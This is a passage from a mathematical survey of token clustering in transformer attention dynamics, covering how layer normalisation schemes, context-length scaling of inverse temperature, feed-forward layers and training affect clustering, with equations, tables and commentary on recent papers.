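These theorems are most relevant to whether training can start, because a network whose tokens have already merged gives no useful gradients to its query and key matrices. They are less relevant to trained weights, since layers that learn from the same data no longer have independent weights. Fedorov and colleagues cite experiments on residual networks in which training added a component that was strongly correlated between successive layers. Their mixture of constant and random updates is a first step toward such networks, although its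 constant part is still the identity.

Koubbi and colleagues see their results as theoretical support for approximating trained transformers with models that use the same weights in every layer. Their deterministic limit applies the same rule at every depth, but that rule averages the outputs of many different heads and need not equal the output of any single set of query, key and value matrices. The theorem also assumes that the layers are independent, so it does not cover the correlations that training creates.

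In a deep network, a small component of the weights that is correlated across layers can outweigh the initial randomness, because its effect grows in proportion to the depth $L$, while the effect of the random part grows only like $\sqrt L$. Over 100 layers, a component shared by all layers and one tenth as large as the random part moves the tokens just as far.

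## How normalisation and context length change the speed of clustering

The rescaling in SA after each attention update corresponds to Post-LN, the original transformer design. GPT and LLaMA instead use Pre-LN, which normalises only the vectors that enter the attention block and lets the tokens grow in norm. *Normalization in Attention Dynamics* (Karagodin, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes six normalisation schemes with one equation, using identity matrices and omitting feed-forward layers. The equation tracks only the tokens' directions, because a transformer usually normalises its tokens once more before the output.

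### The same attention vector at different speeds

Write each token as $x_i=r_i\theta_i$, where $r_i$ is its length and $\theta_i$ its direction, and let $A_i$ be the softmax-weighted average of all the directions. Under Pre-LN, the token moves with velocity $\dot x_i=A_i$. The part of this velocity along $\theta_i$ changes the token's length, and the rest turns it:

$$\dot r_i=\langle\theta_i,A_i\rangle,\qquad \dot\theta_i=\frac1{r_i}\mathbf P_{\theta_i}^{\perp}A_i.$$

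The factor $1/r_i$ appears because a push of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. The other schemes give the same equation with a speed factor $s_i$ in place of $r_i$.

| Scheme | What each layer does | Speed factor $s_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Post-LN | Adds the attention output, then rescales the token | $1$ |
| Pre-LN | Normalises only the input of attention | $r_i$ |
| Peri-LN | Normalises the input and the output of attention | $r_i\lVert A_i\rVert$ |
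| Mix-LN | Post-LN in early layers, Pre-LN in later ones | $1$, then $r_i$ |
| nGPT | Normalises the attention output, multiplies it by a learned number $\alpha_t$, adds it and rescales the token | $\lVert A_i\rVert/\alpha_t$ |
| Square-root scaling | Post-LN, with the update at time $t$ divided by $\sqrt{t+1}$ | $\sqrt{t+1}$ |

Tokens can have different speed factors, so two schemes can send the same tokens along different paths.

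Karagodin and colleagues prove that random tokens converge to one direction with probability one under Post-LN, nGPT and square-root scaling. For the three schemes in which tokens grow, the theorem allows one exception, in which the growth rate of some token's length comes arbitrarily close to zero at late times. They exclude this exception for Pre-LN and Peri-LN when $n<e^\beta$, which for 32 tokens requires $\beta$ above about 3.5. Their claim that the theorem holds whenever $Q^\top K=V$ is a fixed symmetric matrix cannot be true in general, because some of these matrices have stable pairs of opposite clusters by Kuehn and Yoon's criterion.

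### Exponential and polynomial clustering

In the equiangular model, tokens that start with equal lengths also share one speed factor $s$, so the equation for their cosine $\rho$ is the one for SA with its right side divided by $s$. Close to a single cluster, it becomes

$$\frac{d}{dt}(1-\rho)\approx-\frac2s(1-\rho).$$

Under Post-LN, $s=1$ and $1-\rho$ falls like $e^{-2t}$. Under Pre-LN, the norms of nearly aligned tokens grow at a rate close to 1, so $s\approx t$ and $1-\rho$ falls like $1/t^2$. Ignoring constants, $1-\rho$ at $t=10$ is about $2\times10^{-9}$ under Post-LN and 0.01 under Pre-LN. Peri-LN and Mix-LN also have the $1/t^2$ rate, and square-root scaling gives $e^{-4\sqrt t}$. Karagodin and colleagues group nGPT with the polynomial schemes, but their formula gives exponential decay if $\alpha_t$ is constant.

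The case $\beta=0$ shows why clustering under Pre-LN is polynomial. Every token receives the same vector, so under Pre-LN the difference between any two tokens never changes. Their directions become similar only because their common part grows. If the tokens start at right angles with length one, their cosine similarity $\rho$ and length $r$ satisfy $1-\rho=1/r^2$ exactly. For 32 tokens at $t=10$, $1-\rho$ is 0.013, compared with $7\times10^{-8}$ under Post-LN.

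Pre-LN hardly delays the first half of this process, but the cosine reaches 0.99 at $t=11.3$ instead of $t=4.03$. At higher inverse temperatures, even the first half takes much longer, as the following times for 32 tokens show.

| β | Time to cosine 0.5, Post-LN | Time to cosine 0.5, Pre-LN |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.95 |
| 5 | 6.0 | about 140 |
| 10 | about 445 | more than $10^{190}$ |

At $\beta=10$, each token attends almost entirely to itself. With an identity value matrix, each layer therefore adds a vector in the token's own direction, so its norm grows at nearly full speed while its direction stays the same. By the time the other tokens could have moved it, its norm is too large for them to change its direction. Metastable clusters would then be permanent in practice, but this extreme delay depends on the identity value matrix.

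Another theorem extends the rates to tokens whose pairwise angles are not all equal. It allows any query and key matrices with $\|Q^\top K\|\le1$, but still requires $V=I$ and tokens that are already almost aligned. For 32 tokens at $\beta=1$, all the tokens must lie within about a quarter of a degree of one another. The theorem therefore describes only the final stage of a single cluster's collapse.

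### Fast early layers

Peri-LN, which Google's Gemma 3 reportedly uses, differs from Pre-LN mainly in the early layers. For random tokens at $\beta=1$, Karagodin and colleagues prove that the attention output $A_i$ is short, because it averages many nearly perpendicular vectors: with high probability, $\|A_i\|$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}+\log n/d$. Peri-LN rescales this output to length one before adding it to the token, so the first layer turns tokens much further than it does under Pre-LN.

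"Normalization in Attention Dynamics" recommends Peri-LN because it moves tokens substantially in the first layers and keeps moving them in deep ones. In the model, however, tokens that move early also cluster early. At $\beta=0$, a single full layer raises the cosine similarity between 32 perpendicular tokens from 0 to 0.58 under Peri-LN, but only to 0.09 under Post-LN or Pre-LN. The recommendation therefore assumes that movement improves the representation, which cannot be tested within the model.

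### Simulations with random weights

Karagodin and colleagues also simulated attention with random weight matrices and random tokens. Their main plot uses 128 tokens of dimension 512, one head and $\beta=\sqrt d$, with each curve averaged over 100,000 runs. As the formulas predict, Peri-LN and nGPT raised the mean cosine fastest at first, and Post-LN and nGPT later brought the tokens together faster than Pre-LN and Peri-LN.

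The agreement does not extend to the length of the tokens, which grows like $t$ in the formulas but grew like $\sqrt t$, as in a random walk, in earlier studies of randomly initialised transformers. Karagodin and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch. Clustering should still slow down when length grows like $\sqrt t$. If the layers have independent weights, clustering depends on the sum of the squared turning steps, as in the models with common noise. These steps have size $1/\sqrt t$, so their squares have size $1/t$ and the sum grows only like $\log t$.

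### Whether Pre-LN uses depth better

The slower rate means that tokens remain distinguishable for longer. Rigollet takes this as confirmation of the practical wisdom that Pre-LN makes better use of depth, but the mathematics does not establish that. The same factor $1/r$, where $r$ is the token's length, also reduces how far each later layer can turn a token. Once a token has length 50, an attention output of length at most one can turn it by at most about 1.1°. If length equals the layer number, layers 51 to 100 contribute only about 15% of the turning time $\int dt/r$ accumulated since layer 1.

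This matches the "curse of depth", a problem that Karagodin and colleagues mention in their introduction. Deep layers of large language models can do so little that engineers can remove some of them without losing much performance. Slow clustering and idle layers both result from the growing length of the token vectors. Karagodin and colleagues train no models, so their paper doesn't show which effect matters more for trained performance.

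### Why long inputs flatten attention

The number of tokens also changes the speed of clustering. If every pair of tokens has cosine 0.5 and $\beta=10$, a token's score with itself is 5 higher than with any other token, so its own softmax term is $e^5\approx148$ times as large. The token gives itself 83% of its attention among 32 tokens, 13% among 1,024 and 0.15% among 100,000. With $\beta$ fixed, the many small terms eventually outweigh the single large one as the number of tokens grows, and attention approaches a plain average.

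Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, ask how fast $\beta$ must grow to prevent this. They set $\beta=\gamma\log n$, which turns $e^{\beta c}$ into $n^{\gamma c}$. If all pairs have cosine $\rho$, a token's own term is $n^\gamma$, and the other terms add up to about $n^{1+\gamma\rho}$. The two are equal when $\gamma=1+\gamma\rho$, so the threshold is

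$$\gamma=\frac1{1-\rho}.$$

Let $p$ be the share of attention that a token gives itself. For large $n$, one attention layer without a residual connection produces tokens whose cosine is

$$\frac{\rho}{\rho+p^2(1-\rho)}.$$

Below the threshold $p$ tends to 0, at the threshold to ½, and above it to 1. For $\rho=0.5$, the threshold is $\gamma=2$.

| γ, for ρ = 0.5 | Output cosine, attention alone | Output cosine, with residual connection |
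|---|---|---|
| below 2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| above 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last column assumes tokens of length one and a residual connection of weight one. The residual connection prevents a complete collapse in one layer but does not change the threshold.

These are limits for infinitely many tokens, and the change is gradual at ordinary lengths. With 1,024 tokens and attention alone, the output cosine is about 0.98 at $\gamma=1.5$ and 0.58 at $\gamma=2.5$.

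The same threshold applies to gradients. Below it, the mean squared singular value of the layer's derivative without the residual connection tends to zero, so attention passes on hardly any training signal.

The balance at the threshold does not last through several layers. At $\gamma=2$, the first layer raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.8, which moves the threshold to $\gamma=5$. Since $\gamma=2$ is far below this new threshold, the second layer sends the cosine to 1. In the exact equiangular model, a fixed $\gamma$ above the initial threshold keeps the tokens from clustering only by making attention change them very little.

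Chen and colleagues prove that, for tokens with unequal cosines between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the smallest cosine rises when $\gamma<1/(1-\rho_1)$ and attention leaves the tokens almost unchanged when $\gamma>1/(1-\rho_2)$. Values of $\gamma$ between these thresholds are more useful because, under further assumptions, a token then attends mainly to a small group of similar tokens. In their simulations of one layer with random Gaussian tokens, the transition is sharp in high dimension and gradual in low dimension.

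### Why other models give other growth rates

The logarithm comes from assuming that the gap between a token's highest score and the others stays fixed as $n$ grows. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) instead studies random query and key matrices, which produce Gaussian scores. If $n$ independent scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, and the softmax denominator is about $ne^{\sigma^2/2}$. The largest score's exponential, $e^{\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}}$, becomes comparable to the denominator at $\sigma=\sqrt{2\log n}$, so $\sigma$ needs to grow only like $\sqrt{\log n}$.

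Above this threshold, attention concentrates on a few arbitrary tokens, which can make training unstable. Giorlandino and Goldt tested both sides of the threshold with a 60-layer BERT model on a collection of short stories. Models initialised in either collapsed regime failed to train. Their derivation uses methods from statistical physics, but its predictions closely matched the mean cosines they measured at initialisation.

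Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, obtain a third law by placing the tokens at random on the sphere around a fixed query. The neighbourhood that the query attends to, about $1/\sqrt\beta$ wide, contains about $n\beta^{-(d-1)/2}$ of them. The number stays constant if

$$\beta\approx n^{2/(d-1)}.$$

For $d=3$, $\beta$ must grow in proportion to $n$, but for $d=11$ only like $n^{0.2}$. Here $d-1$ is the dimension of the surface on which the tokens lie, which can be much smaller than the dimension of the network. If $\beta$ grows with $n$ but stays below this threshold, attention moves the query only slightly toward denser regions, as in the heat phase of SA. This is a milder effect than in the equiangular model.

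A general formula relates these cases. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, let $N(t)$ be the number of tokens whose score, before multiplication by $\beta$, lies within $t$ of the highest. They prove that the critical inverse temperature is of order

$$\Lambda=\sup_{t>0}\frac{\log N(t)}{t}.$$

Well below this scale, the top two weights become indistinguishable, and well above it, one token receives nearly all the attention. In the equiangular model, all $n$ tokens lie within $t=1-\rho$, so the scale is $\log n/(1-\rho)$, which matches the threshold of Chen and colleagues.

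### Attention scaling in language models

Several methods for long inputs sharpen attention as the input grows. According to Hayase and Karakida, Alibaba's Qwen multiplies the attention scores by a factor of order $\log n/\log n_{\text{train}}$ once the input length $n$ exceeds the training length $n_{\text{train}}$. For a model trained on 8,192 tokens, this raises the scores by about 15% at 32,768 tokens. SSMax multiplies them by $s\log n$, where each head learns its own $s$. Chen and colleagues list SWAN-GPT as another method with logarithmic scaling.

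Chen and colleagues present their theorem as a justification for Qwen's scaling and for YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, but the theorem fits YaRN poorly. Their own table gives YaRN's factor as $(\log n)^2$, which exceeds $\gamma\log n$ for every fixed $\gamma$ once $n$ is large enough. As the context grows, attention in their model would eventually leave the tokens unchanged.

Experiments do not identify $\log n$ as the best scaling for $\beta$ either. Hayase and Karakida ran Qwen-7B-Chat on texts longer than its training length, with $\beta$ proportional to $(\log n)^\xi$. The model predicted the text best with $\xi$ between 2 and 2.5, rather than the default of 1. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model with a separate learned inverse temperature for each context length up to 1,024. An exponent of 0.4 to 0.5 best fitted the learned values for lengths from 64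 to 1,024. Because $\log n$ rises by a factor of only 1.7 over that range, the fit is weak evidence about much longer inputs.

Training can also sharpen attention without an explicit factor, by increasing the norms of the query and key matrices. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that attention heads in the later layers of the language models Pythia and OLMo operate at low temperature, some with extremely concentrated weights. The flattening calculation holds $\beta$ and the cosines fixed, so it describes how a given head behaves as its input gets longer, and does not imply that trained heads average over all their input tokens.

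## What feed-forward layers and training do to clustering

Apart from a few results on random weights, the theorems so far leave out the feed-forward layers. Rigollet omits them for clarity and expects that adding them would not change the core behaviour. Geshkovski and colleagues described analysing the full model as an open problem. Three papers from 2026 have begun this work, and their results depend strongly on the weights. A feed-forward layer can strengthen clustering, determine where the clusters form, or break them up.

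### One function for all tokens

With a feed-forward term, the equation for token $i$ becomes

$$\dot x_i=\mathbf P_{x_i}^{\perp}\Bigl(\frac1{Z_i}\sum_{j=1}^ne^{\beta\langle Qx_i,Kx_j\rangle}Vx_j+f(x_i)\Bigr),\qquad f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2.$$

A real layer applies attention first and the feed-forward part afterwards, but for small steps this is nearly the same as adding the two.

With identity matrices, attention depends only on the angles between tokens, and most of the proofs on the sphere rely on this. A feed-forward layer has preferred directions, so the angles alone no longer determine how the tokens move.

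As in the models with random layers, the function $f$ is the same for every token, so two tokens at the same point stay together. The layer can only enlarge or reduce existing differences between tokens.

This limits a common view that feed-forward layers protect against collapse. *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls it an established observation that they mitigate rank collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) describes a loop in which attention lowers the rank of the token matrix and the nonlinear function $\sigma$ restores it. A nonlinear layer can send tokens at $u$ and $3u$, which lie on one line, in different directions, but it cannot separate two tokens that are both at $u$. The experiments of Dong and colleagues, which the vision paper cites, gave mixed results on whether feed-forward layers mitigate rank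 collapse.

One layer can have opposite effects at different places on the circle. For example, let $f(x)=(-kx_1,kx_2)$ with $k>0$, which a ReLU layer can compute exactly, and combine it with SA. The layer adds $k\sin2\theta$ to the velocity of a token at angle $\theta$. On its own, it moves almost every token to 90° or −90°. *Random Quadratic Form on a Sphere* (Engel and Shalova, 2026) describes the general case, in which a fixed symmetric linear layer sends almost every token to one of two opposite points.

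Attention shrinks small differences between nearby tokens at a rate of 1. The feed-forward layer raises this rate to $1+2k$ near 90° and lowers it to $1-2k$ near 0°. If $k$ exceeds 0.5, tokens near 0° move apart instead of merging.

The same layer can make two clusters permanent. Suppose half the tokens are near 90° and half near −90°, with each group displaced by a small angle $\varepsilon$ toward the other. Attention increases the displacement at the rate $2s\varepsilon$, where $s=1/(1+e^{2\beta})$ is the share of each group's attention that goes to the other. The feed-forward layer reduces it at the rate $2k\varepsilon$, so the two clusters are stable if $k>s$, which at $\beta=1$ means $k>0.12$.

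Attention alone would merge all the tokens from almost every initial arrangement. Here, adding a feed-forward term about an eighth as strong as the largest possible attention output changes the final state, contrary to Rigollet's expectation.

### Stationary states become discrete

In *Perceptrons and localization of attention's mean-field landscape*, Álvarez-López, Geshkovski and Ruiz-Balet (2026) study which distributions of infinitely many tokens can stay at rest when a feed-forward layer acts on them. They mainly use unnormalized self-attention (USA) with identity query and key matrices and $V=I$ or $V=-I$, and get similar results with the softmax denominator.

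Their method requires an energy, which exists only under a condition on the feed-forward weights. Neuron $j$ measures a token's component along a vector $a_j$ and pushes the token along another vector. The two vectors must be parallel, so that the push is $\omega_j\sigma(a_j\cdot x)a_j$ for some number $\omega_j$. The combined pushes then follow the slope of a landscape $v$ on the sphere, and the energy becomes

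$$E(\mu)=E_\beta(\mu)+\frac12\int v(x)\,d\mu(x),\qquad v(x)=\sum_j\omega_j\varphi(a_j\cdot x),\quad\varphi'=2\sigma.$$

*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) starts from an energy assigned to each token separately and derives the same structure. A gradient step on that energy gives a feed-forward layer whose input and output matrices share their weights. Ordinary training does not require these matrices to share weights.

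Under attention alone, the uniform distribution is stationary, and repulsive attention ($V=-I$) drives tokens toward it. Adding a feed-forward layer generally makes it no longer stationary. Álvarez-López and colleagues prove the following results, which hold for both attractive and repulsive attention because the sign of $V$ does not affect which states are stationary.

| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
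| Circle, ReLU, and a landscape $v$ whose kinks do not cancel | Every stationary distribution consists of finitely many points |
| Circle, analytic activation such as GeLU | Every strictly stable stationary distribution consists of finitely many points |
| Sphere of any dimension, under either set of conditions | The tokens occupy a set of zero volume |
| Sphere of any dimension, analytic activation that is zero at most at 0 | A distribution that occupies infinitely many points can be stationary only for exceptional values of the weights and $\beta$ |

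For ReLU on the circle, the proof divides the circle into arcs on which the same neurons are active. On each arc the total velocity is an analytic function of the angle, and it is zero wherever a token rests. If a stationary distribution occupied infinitely many points, some arc would contain infinitely many of these zeros. An analytic function whose zeros accumulate at a point is zero everywhere, so attention would have to cancel the push exactly on that arc. Only a smooth density covering the whole circle can do this. The same density would also have to cancel the push on the neighbouring arc, where different neurons are active, and it can do both only if the kinks in the landscape cancel.

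The general result on exceptional weights is weaker than the claim that stationary states are generically discrete, because the exceptional weights depend on the distribution. The theorem therefore does not identify weights for which every stationary distribution is discrete. Álvarez-López and colleagues acknowledge that non-discrete stationary distributions remain possible, for example with linear activations. With the linear layer from the circle example, $k=0.1$ and $\beta=1$, the smooth density $(1+0.37\cos2\theta)/2\pi$ is stationary under USA.

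Finitely many tokens always occupy finitely many points, so discreteness is informative only in the mean-field limit. It also does not imply that there are few clusters.

If attention is attractive, the energy is highest when all tokens are at a point where $v$ is largest. The feed-forward layer thus determines the location of the single cluster with the highest energy, although states with several clusters can also be stable, as in the circle example.

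Repulsive attention limits how much the tokens can concentrate. In a stable state with finitely many clusters on the circle, any group of two or more distinct clusters that all lie within $1/(2\sqrt\beta)$ radians of one another contains at most about 57% of the tokens. This is proved for large $\beta$ and activations with slope at most 1. The proof covers only the circle, but simulations in dimensions 4 to 50 also stayed below this value.

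In other simulations, Álvarez-López and colleagues tested whether the feed-forward layer fixes the positions of the clusters. They simulated 1,000 tokens on the circle at $\beta=10$ from ten random starts, with the same GeLU weights each time. The clusters formed in nearly the same places in every run, but without the feed-forward layer their positions changed from run to run.

These simulations are less informative about how many clusters are permanent. In the runs with attractive attention and ReLU, the landscape had a single peak, and Álvarez-López and colleagues suspect that the several clusters they counted were metastable. With repulsive attention and ReLU, some tokens stayed spread out in regions where no neuron was active.

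### Steering every token to a chosen point

Maranzatto, Akkoc and Ulukus (2026), in *The Role of Feed-Forward Layers in Transformer Dynamics*, ask how strong a feed-forward layer must be to override attention. They keep the softmax denominator and allow any query, key and value matrices.

The attention output is a weighted average of the vectors $Vx_j$, so its length is at most

$$k^*=\|V\|_{\text{op}},$$

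the largest factor by which $V$ lengthens a vector. Maranzatto and colleagues choose a target $x_0$ and construct a feed-forward layer that pushes every token along the sphere toward $x_0$ with constant strength $k$. Attention can oppose this push with a strength of at most $k^*$. The angle $\theta$ between a token and the target therefore satisfies

$$\dot\theta\le-(k-k^*).$$

If $k>k^*$, every token reaches a small neighbourhood of the target within $\pi/(k-k^*)$ units of time and stays there. The only possible exception is a token that starts exactly opposite the target. With $k^*=1$ and $k=1.1$, this takes at most about 31 units, regardless of the number of tokens or the inverse temperature.

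This construction needs only one neuron, but that neuron must use the unusual activation $\sigma(s)=1/\sqrt{1-s^2}$, modified near the target so that the push fades to zero there. A wider layer with ordinary activations could approximate the same push. Maranzatto and colleagues also sketch a version with several targets, in which the layer sends each token to one of them. A strong feed-forward layer can therefore produce one permanent cluster or several.

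For some value matrices, no weaker feed-forward layer can bring the tokens to rest at the target. One such $V$ rotates every vector by 90°, so $k^*=1$. If all tokens converged to $x_0$, the attention output would approach $Vx_0$, which has length 1 and is perpendicular to $x_0$. Attention would then keep pushing the tokens sideways at a speed close to 1, and a feed-forward push whose length stays below some fixed number less than 1 could not cancel it. The tokens would therefore leave $x_0$, a contradiction. This argument does not rule out a cluster that keeps moving.

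The theorem does not cover most feed-forward layers, which push harder than $k^*$ in some places and less hard in others. The circle example shows that a layer well below $k^*$ can still change how many clusters survive, so $k^*$ is only the threshold for complete control.

Maranzatto and colleagues simulated 100 tokens in dimension 10 at $\beta=1$. With the rotation matrix, the tokens failed to cluster when $k$ was well below 1 and gathered at the target when $k$ was above 1. As the push weakened just below this threshold, their mean distance from the target grew in proportion to $1-k$.

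With random query, key and value matrices, the tokens clustered even when $k$ was below $k^*$, but at a point unrelated to the target. A stronger push brought the cluster closer to the target. In these runs, attention would have formed a cluster anyway, and the feed-forward layer mainly affected where it formed.

### The threshold in three language models

Maranzatto and colleagues also compared feed-forward and attention strength in each layer of three trained language models. For the feed-forward part, they used gradient ascent from many random starting points to estimate $\hat k$, the strongest push tangent to the sphere that the layer gives to any unit vector. For attention, they combined each head's value and output matrices and added the norms of the results across heads to get a bound $k^*$, which they computed with and without a correction for normalisation.

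| Model | Architecture | Feed-forward maximum $\hat k$ against attention bound $k^*$ |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | In the same general range; $\hat k$ is larger in several early layers |
| Pythia-410M | GPT-NeoX, 24 layers | $\hat k$ is larger in a small group of middle layers, and rises again near the end |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Llama, 22 layers | $\hat k$ is small in much of the network, with higher values in a few layers, including the last, where it is close to $k^*$ |

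The three models have no common pattern across depth. Maranzatto and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers can outweigh attention in some regions of the token space, but they note several limits. Real tokens do not lie exactly on a sphere. The maximum $\hat k$ does not measure how large these regions are, and their further experiments suggest that the regions are small. A layer with $\hat k$ above $k^*$ also does not necessarily drive tokens to a single cluster.

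The comparison does not test the steering theorem, because the theorem requires a push stronger than $k^*$ nearly everywhere on the sphere and $\hat k$ describes only the strongest point found. Real tokens may never come near that point.

The attention bound is equally extreme, since attention reaches it only if all heads produce their largest possible outputs in the same direction. A feed-forward layer with $\hat k$ below $k^*$ may therefore still move its tokens more than attention does. Comparing the feed-forward and attention outputs on tokens from real text would better show their relative influence.

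### Which weights training selects

Neither theorem describes the weights of a trained network. The steering theorem constructs a feed-forward layer for a chosen purpose, so it shows only that such a layer exists. The results on stationary states cover a broad class of weights, but training might not produce weights in that class.

*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) instead trains the feed-forward weights. It uses USA at $\beta=1$, with $Q^\top K=V=A$ for a symmetric, positive definite matrix $A$ that has a single largest eigenvalue. There are infinitely many tokens, and each receives independent noise of strength $\varepsilon$. Independent noise simplifies the mathematics but differs from the common noise that random weights produce.

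At depth $t$ the feed-forward layer computes $W_t\sigma(x)$, and only the matrices $W_t$ change during training. Training minimises

$$\ell(\mu_T)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\int_0^T\|W_t\|^2\,dt,$$

where $\ell$ measures the error of the final token distribution $\mu_T$. The integral is a form of weight decay, which penalises large weights.

Isobe and colleagues give the interaction energy a negative sign and add a term for the noise, so attention moves the tokens toward lower energy. When the noise is weak, the energy is a double well. In each of its two lowest states, the tokens form a narrow cloud at one end of the leading eigenvector of $A$, and they have to gain energy to move to the other end.

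Suppose the two largest eigenvalues are 1 and 0.65 and the noise is negligible. A cluster at the bottom of a well then has energy −1.36, a cluster at the second eigenvector has −0.96, and two equal clusters at opposite ends of the leading eigenvector have −0.77. Isobe and colleagues prove that, as the noise goes to zero, every stationary state other than a cluster at the bottom of a well has energy at least 0.40 higher.

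In a deep trained network of this kind, attention first moves the tokens into one of the wells, which adds nothing to the weight decay penalty. The tokens stay there through most of the layers, and in the last layers the feed-forward part can push them out in a direction that lowers the loss.

The push comes late because attention would undo an earlier one. If attention returns displaced tokens to the well at rate $r$, a push made $s$ units of time before the end retains a fraction $e^{-rs}$ of its effect. With $r=1$, a push made five units before the end retains 0.7% of its effect but adds the same weight-decay penalty as a push in the last layer.

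The main theorem concerns weights that minimise the training objective exactly. If $\Delta(t)$ is the difference between the energy at depth $t$ and its minimum, then

$$\Delta(t)\le C\bigl(e^{-at}+e^{-a(T-t)}\bigr).$$

The constants $C$ and $a$ do not depend on the total depth $T$, so in a deep enough network the tokens are very close to the bottom of a well except near the first and last layers. Control theorists call this a turnpike bound, by analogy with a driver who joins a motorway early and leaves it only near the destination.

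The theorem requires the initial tokens to be biased toward a cluster, with an energy low enough that they start near one of the wells. The possible improvement in the loss must also be small relative to the strength of the weight decay. Under the bound, the tokens may still escape in the last layers, but they need not.

A separate result proves that tokens starting at the bottom of a well escape it after a single small step of gradient descent, provided that all feed-forward weights start at zero and that moving the tokens would change the loss to first order. The lower bound on the energy then rises exponentially toward the last layer. The proofs cover the first step of training and its ideal end point, while simulations cover the stages between.

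The simulations used 64 tokens on the circle. Without training, the tokens gathered in one place and stayed there, while all 20 trained runs in the standard setting showed the three phases. Isobe and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 runs at each of three total depths.

| Total depth $T$ | Initial phase | Plateau | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 2.7 | 32.0 | 5.3 |
| 80 | about 2.7 | 71.2 | 6.2 |
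| 120 | about 2.7 | 109.7 | 7.6 |

Almost all the additional depth lengthened the plateau, as the theorem predicts. The theorem requires weight decay, which most runs lacked, but 20 runs with $\lambda=0.01$ gave the same profile. The result was more sensitive to noise and to the tokens' starting positions. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, none of 20 runs showed all three phases. When the tokens started at random positions around the whole circle, they settled in one well in only 13 of 20 runs, and 11 of those runs showed the full profile.

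Tokens can leave the well and still stay clustered. When the loss rewarded the tokens for pointing at right angles to the well, they turned together by about 89° and remained a cluster. When the loss required the tokens to jointly predict a set of words, they spread out in the last layers. They moved by a mean of 44° when the vectors representing the words were widely scattered, and 10° when those vectors were concentrated. So even with the same attention matrix, the task determines whether training turns a cluster as a whole or breaks it up.

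Isobe and colleagues leave open whether pretrained transformers behave as their theory predicts. They note that a long plateau would be consistent with many middle layers in language models contributing little, but they do not claim that their model explains this. Dovonon and colleagues measured mixed effects from feed-forward layers, which is consistent with the theory, where the effects depend on the weights and the task. However, their measurements do not show whether trained networks go through the three phases.

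## Experiments that induce or prevent clustering in trained networks

To test whether similarity between tokens helps or harms a network, researchers change a part of the network that affects clustering, train the network, and measure how well it performs. Measuring the tokens of a finished network shows only how similar they are.

### Weights that shrink or spread the tokens

Pham, Nguyen The and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding*, constrained the attention weights. Their theory concerns attention with a residual connection but no normalisation, the setting in which Geshkovski and colleagues found polytopes. Let $W=Q^\top K$ (up to a scaling factor) and $A=WV^{-1}$. The tokens then obey

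$$A\dot x_i=\nabla f(x_i),\qquad f(u)=\log\sum_{j=1}^ne^{\langle u,Wx_j\rangle}.$$

The function $f$ is convex, so if $A$ is symmetric, the quantity $(x_i-x_j)^\top A(x_i-x_j)$ never decreases. This quantity is a squared distance if $A$ is positive definite, so tokens cannot get closer in that distance, and minus a squared distance if $A$ is negative definite, so they cannot move apart. Pham and colleagues prove that all tokens converge to the origin if $A$ is negative definite and $W$ is positive definite. The earlier result for $V=-I$ and $Q^\top K=I$ is a special case.

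Tokens grow without limit if $V$ has a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$ and their initial components along a corresponding direction all have the same sign. Those components then grow like $e^{\lambda t}$.

The proof of shrinking requires symmetric $A$ and $W$, which ordinary training does not produce. Simulations with random matrices suggested that only the symmetric parts, $(A+A^\top)/2$ and $(W+W^\top)/2$, need the right signs. Pham and colleagues imposed these weaker conditions on a 24-layer language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They wrote each symmetric part as $LDL^\top$, where $L$ is triangular and $D$ is diagonal with entries of a fixed sign, so that training could adjust the weights without violating the conditions.

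Without normalisation and feed-forward layers, the tokens behaved as predicted. Their lengths shrank from layer to layer when the symmetric part of $A$ was negative definite and grew when it was positive definite. When they grew, two-dimensional plots showed groups of tokens moving in similar directions. Similar groups appeared in the later layers of the complete model, although projecting onto two dimensions can make distinct directions look alike.

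GPT-2, trained without any constraint, departed from the theory. When Pham and colleagues removed normalisation and the feed-forward layers, the lengths of token vectors and the distances between them grew exponentially with depth on sequences of 100 tokens. In the complete model, both rose in the early layers, then levelled off or fell.

In GPT-2 XL, DistilGPT2 and Llama 2 13B, about half the eigenvalues of both symmetric parts were positive, so these models do not meet the conditions for shrinking. A GPT-2 XL with randomised weights had the same proportions, so the count is not evidence that training steers networks away from shrinking.

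### Does shrinking hurt performance?

Pham and colleagues tested performance on other networks, which included feed-forward layers and normalisation. These had 16 layers for WikiText-103, 6 for EnWik8 (Wikipedia text read byte by byte) and 12 for ImageNet. The table gives averages over five runs. Lower values are better for both bits per character and perplexity, which is the exponential of the prediction loss. In all three constrained versions, the symmetric part of $W$ was positive definite.

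| Symmetric part of $A$ | WikiText-103, test perplexity | EnWik8, bits per character | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint on $A$ or $W$ | 32.37 | 1.331 | 71.80% |
| Negative definite ("convergence") | 33.05 | 1.350 | 71.34% |
| Half positive, half negative eigenvalues | 32.78 | 1.345 | 71.60% |
| Positive definite ("divergence") | 32.07 | 1.324 | 71.96% |

The order is the same on all three tasks, but the differences are small. On WikiText-103, the divergence constraint lowered perplexity by 0.30, while the standard deviation between runs of the same setting was 0.10 to 0.13.

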